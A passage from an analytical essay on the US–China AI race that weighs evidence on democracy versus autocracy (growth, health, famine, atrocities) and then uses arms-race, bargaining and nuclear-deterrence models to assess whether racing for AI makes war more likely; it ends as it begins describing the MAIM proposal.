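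The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared India and China in their 1989 book *Hunger and Public Action*. Democratic India had escaped anything like the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, which they thought had killed nearly 30 million people. But in the mid-1980s, India's ordinary death rate was 12 per thousand a year, while China's was 7. In a population of 781 million, that difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. Poverty and poor health care were therefore killing about 31 million people in India every eight years, roughly as many as China had lost in its famine.

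The worst cases deserve more weight when a country cannot recover from them. China abandoned the Great Leap Forward and later grew much richer. If AI made a political order permanent, nobody could change course, so a small chance of a terrible government would matter far more than in an ordinary comparison of countries.

### Democracy and growth

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and concluded that a country that becomes a democracy is about 20% richer per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. For decades before that, economists had found no consistent link between democracy and growth. To limit the effect of errors in any one index, the study counted a country as democratic only when several sources agreed, yielding 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it.

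Countries don't become democracies at random, which makes the effect hard to measure. Dictatorships tend to fall when the economy is shrinking, so a new democracy often inherits a slump, and a simple comparison might blame democracy for it. Acemoglu and colleagues tried three ways around the problem:

- They compared each country with its own past, after allowing for the path its economy had been on. This gave a gain of about 20%.
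- They estimated how likely each country was to democratise, given its recent economic history, and used this to compare countries that did with similar ones that did not. The gain was 20–25%.
- They used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves. A wave among a country's neighbours makes it more likely to democratise for reasons that have little to do with its own economy. The gain was about 25%.

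The methods' agreement is reassuring, though the third would be biased if something else that spread through a region, such as new trade, also made its countries richer. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to account for such shocks. They also found signs that democracies invest more, provide better schooling and health care, and suffer less unrest, but they were less sure of these explanations than of the overall effect.

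A gain of 20% over 25 years is about 0.7% a year. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not noticeably richer after five or six years and only a little richer after 10 to 15.

The effect is also far too small to explain why Americans are richer than Chinese people. China's GDP per person was about $14,000 in 2025. Adding 20% would bring it to about $16,700, while the American figure is around $90,000. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as when each country industrialised and the policies each has followed. The estimate describes a typical democracy in the sample, which includes countries such as Bangladesh and Nepal that struggle with corruption and weak government.

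Official figures may hide part of democracy's advantage. The economist Luis Martínez compared reported growth with the light that satellites record at night, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%. On that estimate, an autocracy that grew by 4% would report 5.4%. If it then became a democracy and reported honestly, its growth would appear to fall even if its real growth stayed the same.

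### Health and famine

The evidence on health is more mixed. In a 2012 study of 28 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, Masayuki Kudamatsu compared children born to the same mother before and after her country became a democracy. The share who died in infancy was 1.2 percentage points lower among those born after, a drop of about 12% of the average rate. Comparing siblings rules out many differences between families, but not the effects of other changes in Africa after the Cold War.

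Michael Ross reached a less favourable conclusion in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006). Earlier studies had often left out authoritarian states that published little data, and some of those states had good health records. Once Ross filled the gaps with estimates, democracy appeared to make little or no difference to infant and child deaths. Both results could be right, since democracy may help in some poor countries even if democracies as a group have no clear lead.

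Famine offers stronger evidence. Sen claimed that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. Governments can usually prevent mass starvation at modest cost, for example by paying people to work on public projects so they can buy food. A free press tells the government that people are going hungry, and elections give it a reason to act. China had neither during the Great Leap Forward, so nobody challenged the false harvest reports and the state kept taking grain from starving villages.

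Critics such as Olivier Rubin cite famines or severe food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. These killed far fewer people than the great famines under dictatorships, as Sen's defenders can point out. They can also argue that Malawi and Niger were not yet functioning democracies, but excluding every democracy that has a famine would make Sen's claim true by definition. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that elections and a free press make very large famines much less likely. Drèze and Sen's comparison shows that these institutions do less about chronic hunger, which rarely makes the news.

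Elections also mainly protect people who can vote in them. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under the rule of Britain, a parliamentary democracy whose government Bengalis could not vote out. This is a worrying precedent for the AI race because most people living under an American decisive strategic advantage would have no vote in American elections.

### How much depends on the ruler

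Dictatorships vary much more than democracies in the welfare they deliver, partly because more depends on one person. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, which makes them a good test of whether leaders affect growth. Ordinary changes of government are a poorer test, since voters often remove a leader because the economy is doing badly.

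Growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain. The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially where rulers faced few constraints, and Jones and Olken found no clear effect in democracies. Overall, they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six leaders) added roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. After ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer than under an average leader.

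This partly supports Peter McCluskey's view that a future ruler's character may matter more than the ruler's country. But it also shows why the country matters, since a democracy's constraints limit the harm a bad leader can do, though they may also limit the good an excellent one can do. Someone who cares mainly about the average outcome could be indifferent to that trade-off, while someone who fears permanent disaster should welcome it.

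### China and the United States today

On some basic measures of welfare, the two countries are now surprisingly close.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 79.25 years (2025) | 79.0 years (2024) |
| Mothers' deaths per 100,000 live births | 13.4 (2025) | 18.6 (2023) |
| GDP per person | about $14,000 (2025) | about $90,000 (2025) |
| Average rating of one's own life, from 0 to 10 | 5.9 (2022–24) | 6.7 (2022–24) |
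| Freedom House score, from 0 to 100 | 9 (2025 edition) | 84 (2025 edition) |

The Chinese health figures come from the National Health Commission's *China sees wider healthcare access as system continues to grow* (2026), and the American life expectancy comes from the CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). The two countries' figures cover different years, so they do not show that China has overtaken the United States. In 2024, the American death rate fell by 3.8% and life expectancy rose by 0.6 years. Tsai reported in *Provisional Data* (2026) that the death rate fell by another 4.6% in 2025. If life expectancy responded in the same way, it reached about 79.7 years, slightly higher than China's.

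Life expectancy in China is nearly the same as in the United States, though China spends much less on health care. It spent 6.7% of its GDP on health care in 2025, while the United States spends about 18% of a far larger GDP per person. The United States gets less for its money partly because of deaths from drug overdoses, guns and road accidents, which better hospitals could do little to prevent.

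The United States leads most clearly in income. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) put GDP per person at 99,665 yuan, about $14,000 at the year's average exchange rate. The American figure is more than six times as high. Many things cost less in China, so the gap narrows to roughly three to one after adjusting for prices. But GDP overstates how well Chinese households live, because China invests an unusually large share of its output in factories, housing and railways.

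The strongest evidence for China's system is its reduction of poverty. By the World Bank's count, which uses a line of $1.90 a day, close to 800 million Chinese people have escaped extreme poverty since the late 1970s. No democracy has matched this in absolute numbers. But much of the gain came from ending policies that the Communist Party had itself imposed, such as collective farming. The American poverty rate of 10.6% in 2024 can't be compared with China's figures because the American line is much higher, at about $32,000 a year for a family of four, or $22 a day per person.

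Surveys of well-being can give opposite rankings for the United States and China. In the World Happiness Report for 2025, people rated their lives from 0 to 10, and Americans' average rating was almost a point higher than that of Chinese people. But when Ipsos asked people in 2023 whether they were happy, 91% of Chinese respondents said yes, compared with 76% of Americans. Ipsos ran its survey online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the country's population as a whole. The two surveys also asked different questions, and someone can feel happy without thinking that their life has gone especially well.

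Political rights show by far the largest gap. Freedom House, an American organisation that has received much of its money from the US government, scores countries on matters such as fair elections, free expression and independent courts. Its scores may be off by a few points, but correcting for bias could not close a gap of 75. The American score has also fallen by 10 points since 2010, when it was 94. If political freedom matters for its own sake, this gap counts fully even where health is equal. If freedom matters only through its effects on well-being, the other rows should already reflect most of its value, and counting it again would exaggerate the difference.

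### What Chinese people think of their government

Chinese officials say that their people should judge their system, and in ordinary surveys a large majority judge it favourably. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* (2022) cites a 2018 survey in which 94.6% of Chinese respondents expressed a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government. But people who distrust the government may not want to say so to a stranger, particularly online.

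Researchers use list experiments to overcome this fear. They show one group three harmless statements and a second group the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Each person says how many statements they agree with, but not which ones, so no individual reveals an opinion on the sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.15, about 65% of people must agree with the sensitive one.

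Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares five such experiments, which produced varying results. The earliest, from 2012–13, found trust in the national government only 4 percentage points lower than direct questions did. That survey was conducted face to face, and respondents in such interviews sometimes count on their fingers, which can reveal their answers. The four later experiments put support for the national government or its leaders between 62% and 77%.

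The most recent of the five used two online surveys in 2020, each with about 2,000 people. In the first survey, 94% supported Xi when asked directly. The list method put his support at 65–70%. More than 85% agreed when asked directly that China's system of government was best, but only a little over half did under the list method. The list method also suggested that nearly 40% avoided protest because they feared the consequences, though very few said so when asked directly. Some people may have distrusted even the anonymous list method, in which case true support is lower still.

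Many Chinese people therefore hide their opposition, but many also sincerely support the government. Even 65% is far above the share of Americans who tell pollsters that they usually trust the government in Washington, recently about one in five. This comparison is weak evidence about which people live better, because Americans can read about their government's failures every day, while the CCP decides much of what Chinese people learn about theirs. A population might also sincerely support a government that treats a minority terribly.

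### The worst harms, at home and abroad

The figures below include deaths in which either government played a large part, whether through its own policies, by fighting in a war or by supporting the killers. Comparisons of the two systems often count one country's famine victims but leave out deaths in the other's wars.

| Event | Estimated deaths | Government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward, 1958–62 | 15 to 45 million | China's policies caused the famine |
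| Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.5 to 2 million | China was the regime's main foreign supporter |
| Vietnam War | 1 million to more than 3 million Vietnamese | The United States fought on one side |
| Massacres in Indonesia, 1965–66 | 500,000 to 1 million | The United States encouraged and helped the army |
| Iraq War, 2003–11 | More than 100,000 civilians documented; about 500,000 in some surveys | The United States led the invasion |

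Estimates of deaths in the Great Leap Forward vary widely because few villages kept honest records. Demographers estimate how many people would have died in normal years and subtract that from the number who did. The higher estimates for Iraq come from the same kind of calculation, using household surveys of deaths. Insurgents and militias did much of the killing in Iraq, so the United States did not cause every death alone, but that is no reason to reject these estimates while accepting those for the Chinese famine.

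Even the lowest estimate for the Great Leap Forward is larger than the highest American figures in the table combined. But the Great Leap Forward ended more than 60 years ago, and Mao's successors abandoned the policies behind it. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several. The comparison therefore depends on whether the next few decades will resemble the whole period since 1949 or only the more recent part.

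The Chinese government's worst known abuses in recent years have been in Xinjiang. Researchers estimate from satellite images, leaked police documents and interviews with former detainees that it detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims there from 2017. In August 2022, the UN human rights office found credible evidence of torture and said that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, though it could not confirm the total number. The region's official birth rate fell by almost half in two years, from 15.9 per thousand in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019, amid reports of forced sterilisation. The government says that the camps were voluntary training centres set up to fight terrorism. This denial deserves little weight, because several kinds of evidence contradict it and the government has not let independent investigators check freely.

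In a discussion of the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist argued that the United States had presented liberal democracy as a universal ideal while supporting the massacres in Indonesia. The author replied that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but that its officials evaded democratic safeguards by hiding Cold War operations from Congress and the public. The US government later released the documents, whereas China still prints Mao's portrait on its banknotes.

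Other readers objected that communists use the same excuse when they say that Stalin betrayed communism. The objection is partly fair, because a system's record includes the times when its safeguards failed. But a government that journalists and courts can eventually force to disclose its crimes is different from one that censors discussion of them. Even so, the correction came decades too late for the victims, and if AI made a political order permanent, a correction that slow might never come.

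Democracy also does less to prevent war than people sometimes assume. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes strong evidence that democracies rarely fight each other, but only weak evidence that they fight less overall. So a world of democracies might be very peaceful, but a powerful democracy surrounded by other kinds of state might not be.

Governments can also do great good abroad. The American government estimates that PEPFAR, its programme against HIV, has saved about 25 million lives since 2003, several times the deaths from all the American wars and massacres in the table. This estimate also depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the programme. The Trump administration sharply cut foreign aid in 2025, and the recipients could not vote against the cuts.

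Anyone who gives much weight to the suffering of farmed animals would find neither China's nor the United States' record good, and would see a smaller gap between them than in the human figures alone. China slaughtered about 720 million pigs in 2025, roughly one for every two people. The United States slaughters about 130 million a year, more than one for every three people, as well as over nine billion chickens.

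### A survey about eternal punishment

Some people who worry about the distant future fear that a ruler with advanced AI would deliberately create suffering. The Western religious idea of eternal punishment might seem to count against a Western-led future. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of how common such views are among 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

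Participants rated how far they agreed with three statements. One was that they would, if they could, build a system to inflict endless, unbearable pain on those who deserved it. Another was that if hell did not exist, people should create it. The researchers counted only those who agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" as the right length of extreme pain for the most evil people, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

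Depending on the statement, roughly 16–19% of Chinese participants met all three conditions, compared with 10–14% of Americans. On the question about creating hell, the range was 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. The Chinese result is surprising because most people in China are not religious, and it suggests that people can want eternal punishment without believing in hell.

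The strict test makes careless answers less of a problem. A person who clicked at random would agree with a given statement about three times in seven and choose "Forever" about once in eleven, so only about 4% of random answers would qualify. But there are several other reasons to doubt the difference between the countries:

- The researchers kept only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted to dishonest answers or contradicted themselves badly. In Pakistan, only 13% remained.
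- They recruited Americans and Britons through one website and everyone else through another. In the main American sample, 39% were atheist or agnostic. A smaller American sample from the second website had about 14%, which is much closer to the country as a whole.
- Translation may have changed the meaning of the questions. Before the strict test, 51–57% of participants in China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, compared with 18–20% in the United States and Britain. Many people may simply have been expressing disapproval of evil.

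The samples were also small. If the six countries had contributed equally, each would have had about 180 participants, and a gap of five percentage points could easily have arisen by chance. A stricter selection of 748 people gave similar but somewhat less punitive answers.

The survey undermines any confident claim that Western religion makes an American-led future more likely to include deliberate torment. It is also poor evidence for the opposite claim, because the views of a few leaders would matter far more than the national average, and nobody surveyed the Politburo or the heads of American AI companies. It may be more worrying that at least one in ten people in each country gave such answers.

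### What powerful AI might change

All this evidence comes from countries without powerful AI, and many of the findings depend on conditions that AI could remove. Democracy's benefit for growth, for example, takes decades to appear. If an intelligence explosion transformed the economy within a few years, a difference of 0.7% a year would hardly matter.

Health and schooling might be more vulnerable. Even a selfish ruler usually needs healthy, educated workers, because they produce goods and pay taxes. Oil-rich countries give some idea of what may happen when rulers need workers less. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and has used the money for public services and a national savings fund. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but few political rights. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew very rich while much of the population stayed poor. If AI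 freed governments from depending on workers, the way dictatorships treat people on average today would be a weak guide to how they would treat them then, and the ruler's goodwill would matter more.

Sen argues that democracies avoid famine because a free press warns rulers of a failed harvest and elections give them a reason to respond. AI might provide the warning, but it would not provide the reason, and a government that wanted to starve a rebellious province could use AI to do so more efficiently. The evidence that democracies avoid famine should therefore be a better guide to deliberate harm than to honest mistakes once governments use AI, provided that voters can still remove their leaders.

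Jones and Olken's finding may become more important if AI weakens the courts, officials and soldiers who limit what a leader can do. The United States could then depend on one person's character almost as much as China does. Good AI advice might make rulers more competent, but it would not necessarily make them kinder.

AI might also prevent the deaths in office that made their study possible. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and that advanced AI might extend a dictator's life indefinitely. China's recovery is one of the best arguments that life under the CCP can be fairly good, but it began only after Mao's death in 1976 allowed other leaders to reverse his policies.

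## Whether racing makes war more likely

The welfare difference matters only to people who live to experience it, and a race could start a war that killed a great many people. Political scientists have three standard models of how competition between states leads to war. Each fits part of the AI race, but they imply different remedies.

### When an arms race runs away

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, wrote the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. In it, a country arms in response to its rival's weapons, cuts back because weapons are expensive, and arms a little in any case out of grievance:

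yearly change in A's arms = *k* × B's arms − *a* × A's arms + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly A reacts to B, *a* is how strongly cost restrains A (Richardson called this fatigue), and *g* is A's grievance. B follows the same rule.

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *g* is 10 for both countries. If *k* is 0.3, both stop arming when they reach 10 ÷ (0.5 − 0.3) = 50. If *k* is 0.4, they stop at 100. But if *k* is 0.6, each reacts to the other more strongly than cost holds it back, and they never stop. Starting from 50, each adds 15 in the first year and has about 289 after ten years.

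When the two countries differ, the race escalates without limit if the product of their reaction rates exceeds the product of their fatigue rates. One country that reacts weakly can therefore be enough to prevent this. If A reacts at 0.6 and B at 0.3, with fatigue still at 0.5, the race levels off with A at about 157 and B at about 114. But B ends up behind, which advocates of racing refuse to accept.

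An AI race could be less stable than a battleship race. Unlike battleships, AI models earn revenue from customers, so cost may do less to slow the race. Each side may also react more strongly if it thinks a small lead could become decisive.

Richardson's model has weaknesses as a forecast. He found that it fitted the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1909 to 1913 very well, but later studies often found that a country's military budget followed its own previous budget more closely than its rival's. The equations also don't predict when a race turns into a war. The Soviet Union and the United States raced for four decades without fighting each other directly. Richardson thought his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

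### Fear or ambition

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis set out two accounts of why rivals fight. In the spiral model, both sides are mainly afraid and are caught in a security dilemma, so firmness makes matters worse. Many historians have explained the outbreak of war in 1914 this way. In the deterrence model, one side is aggressive and will take whatever it can at little risk, so concessions make matters worse. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

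The advice depends on which kind of rival a country faces. These invented figures show the chance of war under each policy.

| | Rival is afraid | Rival is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand firm** | 20% | 5% |
| **Reassure** | 5% | 25% |

If *p* is the chance that the rival is afraid, standing firm carries a risk of 5% + 15% × *p*, and reassurance carries a risk of 25% − 20% × *p*. Reassurance is safer when *p* is above about 57%. American hawks and doves could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about policy, because they disagree about how likely China is to be afraid.

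It is hard to tell whether a rival is frightened or aggressive, since either kind of country may build the same weapons. Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the danger is smaller when countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defence is easier than attack. The first condition is hard to meet with AI, because the same model might find software weaknesses for its owner to fix or to exploit. A missile shield looks defensive to the country that builds it, but its rival may see it as preparation for a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation.

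In the collection commissioned by Perry World House, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would distinguish military AI from civilian AI by giving it distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join partly to keep access to rich markets. This might reassure a frightened rival, but an aggressive one would have a strong incentive to pass off its military systems as civilian.

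### When a shift in power makes war rational

In the third model, war destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a deal that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may still fail to reach it.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each 15. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each at least 35. Now suppose each privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each expects 55 from war, and no split of 100 can give both 55. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and to hide the weapons it plans to use.

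Better information would solve that problem, but not what Fearon calls the commitment problem, which arises when power is about to shift. Suppose 10 of the 100 is at stake now and 90 later, and the declining country's chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 20% in between.

- Fight now: 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35.
- Wait: at most 10 now, if the rising country gives up everything at stake today, plus 0.2 × 90 = 18 later, for a total of 28.

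The declining country does better by fighting, even if it knows its rival's strength exactly. The rising country would promise to be generous later, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

In general, if the chance of winning falls from *d* to *e* and war costs *c*, preventive war pays when

90 × (*d* − *e*) > 10 × (1 − *d*) + *c*.

The left side is what the declining country will lose from the shift. The right side is the largest extra concession it could get today, plus the cost of war. In the example, 27 is greater than 5 + 15. If the chance of winning fell only to 30%, the left side would be 18, which is less than 20, so the country would wait.

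The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If 40 were at stake before the change and 60 after it, waiting could be worth up to 40 + 12 = 52, and peace would be easy to arrange. An intelligence explosion would be close to the worst case because it would leave very little time to offer concessions.

Heavier expected losses discourage the declining country from attacking. If its losses from war were 60, fighting would be worth −10, and it would wait however far its chances were going to fall. In this model, nuclear weapons keep the peace by making war this destructive. This deterrence fails if leaders think an attack will stay limited, or if they regard domination by a rival as worse than having nothing.

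The model also assumes that governments calmly defend their countries' interests. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies these ideas to AI, adds national pride to the causes of war. Leaders may refuse to give up some sovereignty even when giving it up would make their people much safer.

### Arms races and wars since 1816

The historical record might show whether arms races lead to war. In a 1979 study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965, Michael Wallace reported that disputes that followed an arms race led to war far more often than those that did not. Paul Diehl re-examined the evidence in 1983 and found a much weaker link.

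| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Became wars | Other disputes | Became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

The studies' results differ largely because Wallace and Diehl counted differently. Wallace split large wars into pairs of countries, so the two world wars supplied many of his 26 cases, although the pairs were hardly independent. His index of arms races could also give a high score when only one side was arming fast. Diehl merged many of the pairs and required both sides to be building up. That left only 12 arms races, so the difference between 25% and 14% could easily be chance.

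Susan Sample's studies in the late 1990s and early 2000s partly restored Wallace's conclusion. She found that before 1945, mutual military build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to become wars, even after she controlled for other causes. Some pairs of countries that settled one dispute peacefully were at war within five years. After 1945 the link among major powers disappeared, and nuclear weapons are the most likely reason.

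All these studies began with disputes, so they left out any arms race that prevented disputes altogether. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison corrected for this in a 2005 article that Katzke and Futerman cite in *The Manhattan Trap*. They started from a list of rival states and identified arms races whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race were still more likely to have disputes and to go to war. This is evidence against the simple claim that armed rivals deter each other.

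Hostile states both arm and fight, so a correlation between arms races and war does not prove that the races cause wars. In a hypothetical set of 400 disputes, 200 are between bitter enemies, and half of these end in war. The other 200 are between milder rivals, and 5% of these do. The bitter enemies are in an arms race in 160 of their disputes and the milder rivals in 20 of theirs, but racing has no effect on whether they fight. Wars would still follow 81 of the 180 disputes with an arms race, or 45%, and only 29 of the 220 without one, or 13%. A researcher who could not measure hostility would conclude that arms races more than tripled the danger. Studying only rivals, as Gibler and his colleagues did, reduces this problem but does not remove it, since some rivals are more hostile than others. States also arm because they already expect a war.

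The historical record therefore gives only modest grounds for alarm about the AI race. It covers soldiers, ships and military budgets, while much AI spending is commercial. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, and Sample found no link between arms races and war for countries that have them. This would be much less reassuring if either country came to believe that AI could neutralize the other's nuclear weapons.

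### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

In the Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that AI almost certainly could not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. It would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived. To carry out such a strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and destroy them all at about the same moment, without having been able to rehearse under real conditions.

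Destroying every weapon in a large nuclear arsenal is hard, even when each strike is very likely to succeed. Suppose a country keeps its weapons in 300 separate places, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If failures are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and on average three survive. Even at 99.9% each, there is about a one in four chance that at least one survives, which could be enough to destroy a city.

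The defender can also adapt. Fearon suggests decoys, random changes of route, and command systems disconnected from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. If it made missile defence nearly perfect, they could deliver bombs by other means. Russia, apparently worried by American missile defences, has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences would not stop.

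Fearon argues more broadly that nuclear weapons changed what it takes to win a conflict. The stronger side usually wins when neither country has them, but when both do, each applies pressure by running a risk of nuclear war, and a weaker side that cares more can win by accepting more risk. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the United States dictate terms to China, and both countries have less reason to race.

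One reply is that humans cannot judge the limits of what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon accepts that we cannot rule out powers we cannot imagine, but he thinks this would be a poor reason to race. He argues that if AI gave its owner godlike power, no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

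He is less reassuring about the transition than about the eventual outcome. Countries that feared for their deterrents might build more weapons or make them easier to launch, and both steps would raise the chance of an accident. He considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and sees a greater risk in an intense crisis, when each side feels pressure to strike first because it fears the other is about to.

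### What leaders believe

A false belief about AI can lead a government to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for peace than how fast it is advancing. Before launching a preventive attack, a government would have to see a strong reason for it and decide that it was worth the likely response. Much writing about AI and war discusses why a government might want to attack but neglects whether it would decide that the attack was worth the response.

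Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways a preventive war could start and concluded that the probability was low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

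A possible reason, based on Fearon's model, is that a country that alone has AGI is at the height of its power and can expect to decline as others catch up. Suppose its chance of winning a war would fall from 80% to 50%, with the same stakes and costs as before. Fighting now is worth 65 and waiting is worth at most 55, so it gains at least 10 by fighting. The chance of winning also fell by 30 percentage points in the earlier example, but that country gained only 7 by fighting because it was weaker to begin with and its rival had more left to offer it. A country that alone has AGI may also expect a war to do it less damage because it has better weapons.

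If the United States wins the race, it will be the country with a monopoly to protect, though American advocates of racing tend to present China as the likely attacker. China may have little reason to strike beforehand, because bombing American laboratories would stop work it could benefit from. Mueller points out that China could let American companies do the expensive pioneering, steal or copy the results, and hope to put them to better use.

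*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives some evidence that beliefs about AI affect how people want to respond to it. In its exercises, players advised the American government after an AGI had appeared. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would have a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The players were not real leaders deciding whether to risk a war, but those procedures exist partly to catch mistakes.

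Drawing on RAND's work, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI makes war more likely if people believe it will be very powerful (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). He describes a trap for experts: if they warn governments about superintelligence, they may encourage the fears that lead to an attack, but if they keep quiet, governments may be unprepared. However, warnings about loss of control give a government a reason to restrain its own project as well, while warnings about a rival's dominance give it a reason to hurry or to strike.

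### Uncertainty and speed

Sarah Kreps argues for reaching AGI quickly so that governments spend less time guessing about each other. She bases this partly on the early Cold War, from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow understood each other's nuclear forces and intentions poorly and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

She also expects AGI to help keep the peace. It could forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and warn leaders about consequences they had not considered. If both governments used similar simulations, they might at least agree about what a dangerous move would lead to. She assumes that each could estimate the other's rate of progress, for example from test results and computing power in use, without seeing the technology itself.

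That is a demanding assumption, because a race gives both sides reasons for secrecy. Kreps admits that a country could be at a disadvantage if it disclosed its progress and its rival did not. Her proposal also addresses only one of Fearon's two problems. Better information helps if countries would fight because both expect to win. But if they would fight because power is about to shift, clear evidence of the shift may persuade the declining country to attack.

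A rival's AI is hard to measure, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its own systems. Fearon suggests that this risk might make both sides slower to attack, because a general who suspects that hackers have broken into his networks can't be confident that any complicated operation will work. In the middle of a crisis, the same doubt could instead make leaders quicker to attack, if they feared that they would soon be unable to use their weapons at all.

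AI may also leave leaders less time to think. A nuclear missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, and detecting it and confirming the warning take up much of that time. Better sensors might save minutes and prevent false alarms. But once one side's forces act at machine speed, the other will be tempted to automate its own, perhaps including its nuclear launch decisions.

Automated advice might be better than a frightened official's, but Rendall and colleagues see several dangers in relying on it. A system that excels at some tasks may miss something any person would notice, and an enemy may manipulate it. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI that assumed purely rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

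AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. The American and Chinese leaders have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is some comfort, but a person may have very little control if they have only three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation.

### Taiwan's chip factories

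A war over AI could begin with an attack on Taiwan. By common estimates, the island makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and nearly all of those come from one company, TSMC. China has not ruled out taking the island by force, and the United States has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight to defend it.

Some Taiwanese call the island's chip industry a "silicon shield" because China and the United States would both suffer if it stopped. American export controls weaken its deterrent effect on China, because the fewer advanced chips China can buy, the less it loses if the factories close. American companies would still lose the main source of the hardware they train their models on. If China's leaders came to believe they were losing a decisive race, they might see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow the United States without attacking American territory.

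China has good reasons not to blockade or invade Taiwan. Its industry still needs large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, and a blockade would endanger its trade with rich countries. Capturing the island's chip factories would be of limited use, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, so a war there would probably have several causes.

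The race adds to the danger of war mainly by raising the stakes of the existing dispute over Taiwan. It gives the United States a stronger reason to defend the island and China a stronger reason to fear American control of the island's chip factories. American officials hope to reduce US dependence on Taiwan by having TSMC build factories in Arizona. That would leave China with less to gain from a blockade, but over time it might also make Washington less willing to defend Taiwan, which could tempt Beijing to use force.

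### Peace through the threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rivals' fear of each other's AI projects could keep the peace. In 2025 they proposed a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As Hatz explains, they adapted it from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed.

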